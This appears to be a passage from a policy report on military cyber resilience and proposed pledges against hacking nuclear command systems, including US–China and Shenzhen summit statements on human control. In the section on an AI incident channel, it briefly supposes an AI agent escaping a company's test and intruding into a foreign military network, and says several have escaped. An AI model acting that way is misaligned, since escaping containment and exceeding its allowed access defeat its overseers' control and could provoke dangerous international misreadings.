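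Guidance on zero trust has come faster than results. In November 2025 the Pentagon listed 84 minimum and 21 advanced zero trust activities for operational technology, according to Federal News Network's *Five stages to secure military operational technology using zero trust* (2026). Several American agencies published a joint guide in April 2026. On December 3, 2026, about ten months before the end of fiscal 2027, *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) covered a reported data breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud computing platform. Experts called zero trust a moving target, not an end state. *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026) reported the same day that defence leaders were still working to secure old hardware. A breach does not prove that zero trust fails, because the method is supposed to limit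 what intruders can reach once they are inside. Testing whether it does so requires a red team that starts inside the network, since a list of completed activities is not proof.

Strict checks can also block legitimate users. Suppose each check wrongly refuses a legitimate user one time in 100, and a soldier has to pass 20 of them to request artillery fire. The chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. If the checks depend on a distant server, an enemy can cause refusals by jamming the link. Soldiers therefore need checks that work locally and an emergency override that leaves a record. The override should cover urgent but limited actions, such as viewing a map, and exclude dangerous ones, such as installing software on a whole fleet.

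### Protecting position and sensor data

Authenticated position signals protect against spoofing. The satellite adds a code that a forger cannot produce, and the receiver rejects signals without it. An attacker can still jam the signal, or record a genuine one and rebroadcast it with a delay, which shifts the calculated position. The protection also disappears if the receiver falls back on unauthenticated signals under jamming, as some experts suspected the RQ-170 did.

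Combining different types of sensor helps against both forms of attack. Suppose a drone's inertial sensors drift by up to one kilometre an hour. After an hour, the drone cannot use them to detect a false satellite position less than a kilometre from the true one. If it also corrects the drift every ten minutes by matching camera images to a map, the largest undetectable error falls to about 170 metres. But image matching may fail over the sea or in fog, and the software that combines the sensors gives attackers another target.

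All redundancy has this drawback. Two independent links that each work 90 percent of the time keep a drone connected 99 percent of the time. If the equipment that switches between them fails 5 percent of the time, and its failure cuts both links, the figure drops to about 94 percent. That is still better than one link, but more than half of the improvement is lost.

### Varied software and the cost of upkeep

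Running a verified kernel on every drone would remove many flaws but could give them all the same flaw if one of the kernel's assumptions were wrong. Using different designs limits that risk. In the earlier calculation, where each design had a 10 percent chance of a fatal flaw, four designs did better than one whether the defence needed 500 or 600 of its 1,000 drones. That calculation left out upkeep, and including it changes the result.

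Suppose an enemy finds one fatal flaw a year in each design. A maintenance team takes an average of two weeks to close each flaw if it supports one design, and eight weeks if it supports four. On any given date, the single design then has a 3.8 percent chance of having an open flaw, and each of the four has a 14 percent chance.

| Number of designs | Chance of failure if the defence needs 500 drones | Chance of failure if it needs 600 drones |
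|---|---|---|
| 1, repaired in two weeks | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 4, repaired in eight weeks | 1% | 10% |

Four designs now help only if the force can tolerate losing half its drones. Stanton, the Pentagon's cyber defence commander, has prioritised speed, saying in November that his forces could not move fast enough without a standard architecture (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*). He was talking about networks, where slow repairs may well be the greater danger.

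Automatic variation may avoid some of this conflict. The University of Michigan's *DARPA pitted 500 hackers against this computer chip* (2021) describes MORPHEUS, a chip that encrypts and reshuffles key parts of its code and data 20 times a second. It survived a DARPA contest that offered rewards for breaking it. What a hacker learns about one machine soon goes out of date, even for that machine, yet engineers maintain only one design. Reshuffling would not stop an enemy who had stolen a password or sent legitimate commands, as the attackers of Viasat's modems did.

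### Hunting intruders and working without the network

Threat hunting looks for intruders who have already got past the other defences. If each search has an even chance of finding a particular intruder, the intruder has a 50 percent chance of lasting a year with one search and about a 6 percent chance with four. Hunting can also deter attacks by making challengers less sure of their access. In the conventional model, a challenger had to be more than five-sixths sure of its access before attacking. A search with a 20 percent chance of quietly removing the intruder's foothold would lower even a fully confident challenger to 80 percent, below that threshold, unless it checked the foothold and risked being noticed by the hunters.

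Manual fallback protects against an outage whatever its cause, which is valuable when nobody can tell an attack from a fault. It takes training time, and manual work is slower. Units also have to practise with the network really switched off, or they may discover in a war that the paper maps are out of date or that the backup radio needs a code stored on the computer that has failed.

Separating nuclear from conventional networks lowers the risk of inadvertent escalation, but Schneider expects it to cost money and reduce speed. Some information must still pass between them, because nuclear commanders need to know what is happening in the conventional war. One-way links can carry it without giving an intruder a return path. At the 2026 seL4 summit, Andrew Ruef of the Institute for Defense Analyses presented a system that lets a user view and use a display from another network, with seL4 as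 a small, trusted barrier between the two networks.

### Showing resilience without revealing weaknesses

These defences deter only if opponents believe they work. A government can publish some evidence of this at little risk. The seL4 code and proofs are public, so a foreign engineer can rerun the proof checker. A published proof reveals only where its guarantees end, so it is less useful to an enemy than a red team's list of flaws. Open contests, such as the DEF CON demonstration, are easier for politicians to understand than proofs. But a challenger will want to know whether the weapons it faces use the same software as the winning quadcopter.

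Exercises can show that a whole force works without showing how. Suppose a resilient force would work with probability 0.9 and a fragile one with probability 0.3, and the challenger thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the defender's force is resilient. It puts p at

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36,

which is below the threshold of 0.4, so it attacks. The defender then switches off its main networks in front of foreign observers and tries to complete a mission. If a resilient force succeeds nine times in ten and a fragile one three times in ten, a success raises the chance that the force is resilient to 25 percent. That raises p to 0.45, and the challenger stays at home.

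This works only if a fragile force would probably fail the exercise. If the defender can stage the exercise so that any force succeeds nine times in ten, the challenger learns nothing from a success and p stays at 0.36. Letting observers choose the day, or which network goes down, makes staging harder. The defender can keep its software, frequencies and backup procedures secret and let observers see only whether the mission succeeds.

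A public test can also backfire. If the challenger already puts p at 0.45, a failed exercise lowers it to about 0.33 and could invite the attack it was meant to prevent. A government should therefore rehearse in private first, and it has less reason to test in public if the challenger is already deterred. An exercise is most useful against a challenger with hidden access to the main network, who will not believe claims that the network is secure but might be deterred by watching the force fight without it.

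## Proposals to bar cyber attacks on nuclear command

A government can switch off its army's network in front of foreign observers, but it would be unlikely to let them watch a similar test of its nuclear command. Some experts have suggested that nuclear states promise not to carry out cyber operations against one another's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The United States, China and Russia have since made promises about human control and nuclear risk, but none of these forbids hacking.

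### What states could promise

In a 2020 article, James Acton, who developed the argument about entanglement, described three ways a state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under cyber attack. It might mistake spying for an attack. Malware meant for conventional forces might accidentally spread to nuclear systems. Or a third country might break in, and the victim might blame its main rival. Acton thought two remedies were feasible in the short term. Each state could unilaterally refrain from risky operations, and states could agree on norms of behaviour.

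Such restraint can be strict or loose.

| Version | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Disrupting a rival's NC3 or altering its data | Spying on it |
| No intrusion | Entering a rival's NC3 for any purpose | Spying by other means, such as satellites and informants |
| Unilateral restraint | Whatever the state chooses to give up | Changing its mind without breaking an agreement |
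| Senior-level approval | Operations that political leaders have not approved | Any operation they have approved |

The approval rule promises a rival the least, but a government can adopt it immediately and needs no foreign partner.

### Why nobody can inspect compliance

Lindsay noted that spying and sabotage begin with the same break-in. A spy who is already inside a system can install destructive software later, so a pledge not to attack still permits spying that the victim cannot distinguish from preparation for an attack. A pledge not to intrude avoids this problem because any break-in violates it.

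Ordinary inspection cannot verify either pledge. Satellites can count missile silos, but American inspectors would have to examine the computers in Russia's command network to confirm that it was free of American software, and what they learned would help them attack it. Inspecting the suspected intruder instead would require it to open its hacking agencies to a rival, and inspectors would still have little chance of finding a stolen password.

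A state can check for violations of a no-intrusion pledge by searching its own network. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is keeping the pledge, and each search has a 50 percent chance of finding an intruder if one is there. One clean search raises the chance that the rival is complying to 67 percent, and four raise it to 94 percent. The figure after four searches would really be lower, because an intruder hidden well enough to escape one search will probably escape the next. If a search does find an intruder, the government may still not know who it is.

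### Promises about human control

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, formerly the top arms control official on the US National Security Council, says that the United States promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop, and that Britain and France made their own versions of the promise later that year. The United States then worked for a couple of years to get a similar statement from China.

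In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. Vaddi considers that a win but told ChinaTalk, "I wouldn't call it an agreement". He also describes the sentence as much simpler than the American promise of 2022. The Biden-Xi sentence covers the decision but not the information a leader bases it on, which is where a hacker would insert false data.

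Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Both governments said afterwards that they wanted strategic stability, but Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the two official accounts and finds that the governments meant different things by the term. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described plans for the first AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump.

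After a three-day summit in Washington in September, the United States and China announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's account of the talks, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), added that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and work together to prevent misuse of the technology.

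The incident channel could help when one side misreads an intrusion. If an AI agent escaped from a company's test, as several have, and got into a Chinese military network, Washington could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the intrusion. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe this, since a government caught spying could give the same excuse.

### What the leaders signed in Shenzhen

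On November 19, 2026, Trump and Xi met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen, China. They released a declaration, which Xinhua printed in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In the last of its four points, they reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI, cyber operations or nuclear command.

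The declaration also set no timetable for the dialogue, and Putin said it would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that five nuclear powers, including China, Russia and the United States, affirmed the same sentence about nuclear war in January 2022. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the next month.

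The promise about military AI comes from a spoken account by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first promise is broader, because sending one armed drone to attack a truck is a military decision but hardly a major action. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

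Earlier nuclear talks did not last. China and the United States last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. Washington ended its stability talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine. But the Arms Control Association points out that Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen omitted China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts to their arsenals. A pledge about hacking would not require any side to give up warheads, so it might be an easier subject for the new dialogue than limits on weapons.

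### A person deceived by false data

Human control does not stop people from acting on false data, as the June 1980 alarm showed. A president who ordered retaliation for a faked attack would still be complying with the 2024 statement.

People sometimes catch a machine's mistake. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated warning system, Oko, reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, cites the malfunction as a warning about immature systems. Petrov was suspicious partly because the system showed too few missiles for a real first strike. An attacker faking an alarm could remove that reason for doubt by making the system show more missiles.

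States also disagree about what human control means. It may mean that a machine must wait for a person's approval ("in the loop"), or only that a person watches and can intervene ("on the loop"). The second arrangement protects less against forged data, because a person watching a convincing false display has no reason to intervene. Su and colleagues found that states had not defined which actions must remain under human oversight. Vaddi imagines a future president approving one broad attack plan, after which autonomous weapons strike their targets without further approval. The United States has no autonomous nuclear weapons of this kind now, but a government that used them could still say that a human had made the decision.

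Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the principle necessary but insufficient. He proposes a formal commitment to human control, automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation, regular reports on the use of AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits. These measures would mostly restrain a state's own machines, and a firebreak would not stop a general who believed a forged warning from acting on it by telephone.

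Kimball also wants nuclear states to stop planning for prompt retaliation, a change that would help more against falsified data. If officers need 40 minutes to discover that a warning is forged, and the plan requires a decision within 20, their control over the decision does little good. A state that can wait has time to check its other sensors, or to see whether any warheads arrive.

### What an unverified pledge could achieve

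A no-intrusion pledge would mainly help by reducing the number of intrusions that a frightened government could misread. Suppose that in a crisis a government puts the chance that its rival is preparing a nuclear first strike at 2 percent. If the rival is preparing one, the government has a 90 percent chance of finding an intruder in its own NC3. If the rival is not, the chance is 30 percent when spying is routine, but only 2 percent when both sides mostly keep a pledge.

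| | Spying is routine | Both sides mostly keep a pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding an intruder when no strike is coming | 29% | 2% |
| Estimated chance of a strike after finding an intruder | 6% | 48% |

The pledge makes innocent intrusions much rarer, but it makes each one far more alarming. Whether it reduces the danger depends on how likely a strike must seem before the government gives field commanders authority to launch. Suppose a government does so whenever it thinks a strike is more than 5 percent likely. It would delegate needlessly in 29 crises out of 100 without the pledge and in two with it. A government that waits until the chance exceeds 25 percent would never delegate because of routine spying without the pledge, but would do so needlessly in two crises out of 100 with it.

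In the wargame with 580 players, vulnerability tended to make players more restrained, although some teams delegated launch authority. If real leaders are equally cautious, a pledge not to launch cyber attacks on nuclear command would bring less benefit than if they were nervous. The pledge would be safer for both cautious and nervous governments if they could ask the rival about an intruder before acting.

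A pledge could also impose discipline within the government that makes it. Intelligence officials who want better information have little reason to consider how an operation might frighten a foreign general. An approval rule would leave the decision to the president, who has more reason to consider this. The rule would also require planners to find out whether a conventional target shares links with nuclear forces, which would reduce the risk of malware spreading to unintended systems. It would lose much of its value if requests became so frequent that leaders signed them without reading them.

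Large nuclear powers would give up little military advantage by promising not to launch cyber attacks on each other's nuclear command, since secret access seldom makes it worthwhile to attack a large arsenal. The United States would find it harder to make that promise to North Korea, whose smaller arsenal is a more tempting target.

### Lost intelligence and blurred boundaries

A government that pledges not to enter a rival's nuclear command networks loses more intelligence than one that pledges only not to attack them. Spies inside those networks might learn that an alarming movement of bombers is only an exercise, or that an alert has ended, and a government most needs that reassurance in a crisis. A ban on attacks alone preserves this intelligence but does not ease the rival's fear of the spies.

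A government that trusted a pledge might also search its networks less often or put off building a spare command post. That would be a serious mistake, because a state planning a nuclear first strike would have no reason to keep a promise about hacking. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider recommends measures that work whether or not the rival is honest: extra command and data-processing centres, or at least stronger defences for the existing ones.

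Negotiators would also have to agree on what the pledge covers. According to Su and colleagues, the Chinese term for NC3 refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning and directing forces. The United States might therefore consider hacking a warning radar a violation when China did not.

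Entanglement makes it harder to decide which systems the pledge should cover. If it protected every system with a nuclear role, a state could shield its conventional headquarters from cyber attack by giving it a minor nuclear task. If it left out shared systems, it would permit attacks on the data centres and satellites that most worry Schneider and Acton. A complete list of protected systems would settle many arguments but would give an enemy a list of targets.

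States could begin with systems whose nuclear role is already public, such as missile silos and dedicated warning satellites. The most realistic choice for these systems seems to be a pledge not to attack them, combined with a rule that senior officials must approve any intrusion. Governments would give up attacks they would rarely have reason to carry out, but keep the intelligence they are least likely to surrender. This should reduce the number of intrusions, though a state could still mistake the remaining espionage for an attack.

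### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen summit, countries at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to two more years of talks on lethal autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that delegates will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference did not decide whether any future rules will be binding. It works by consensus, so a single country can block an accord.

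The talks, held under a treaty on conventional weapons, concern weapons that find and attack targets with little or no human oversight. They do not cover cyber operations against nuclear command, but an agreement could still affect the drones discussed earlier. If it required a person to approve each attack, a drone that lost its radio link would have to hold its fire, so an enemy could stop a whole fleet from attacking by jamming its radio links.
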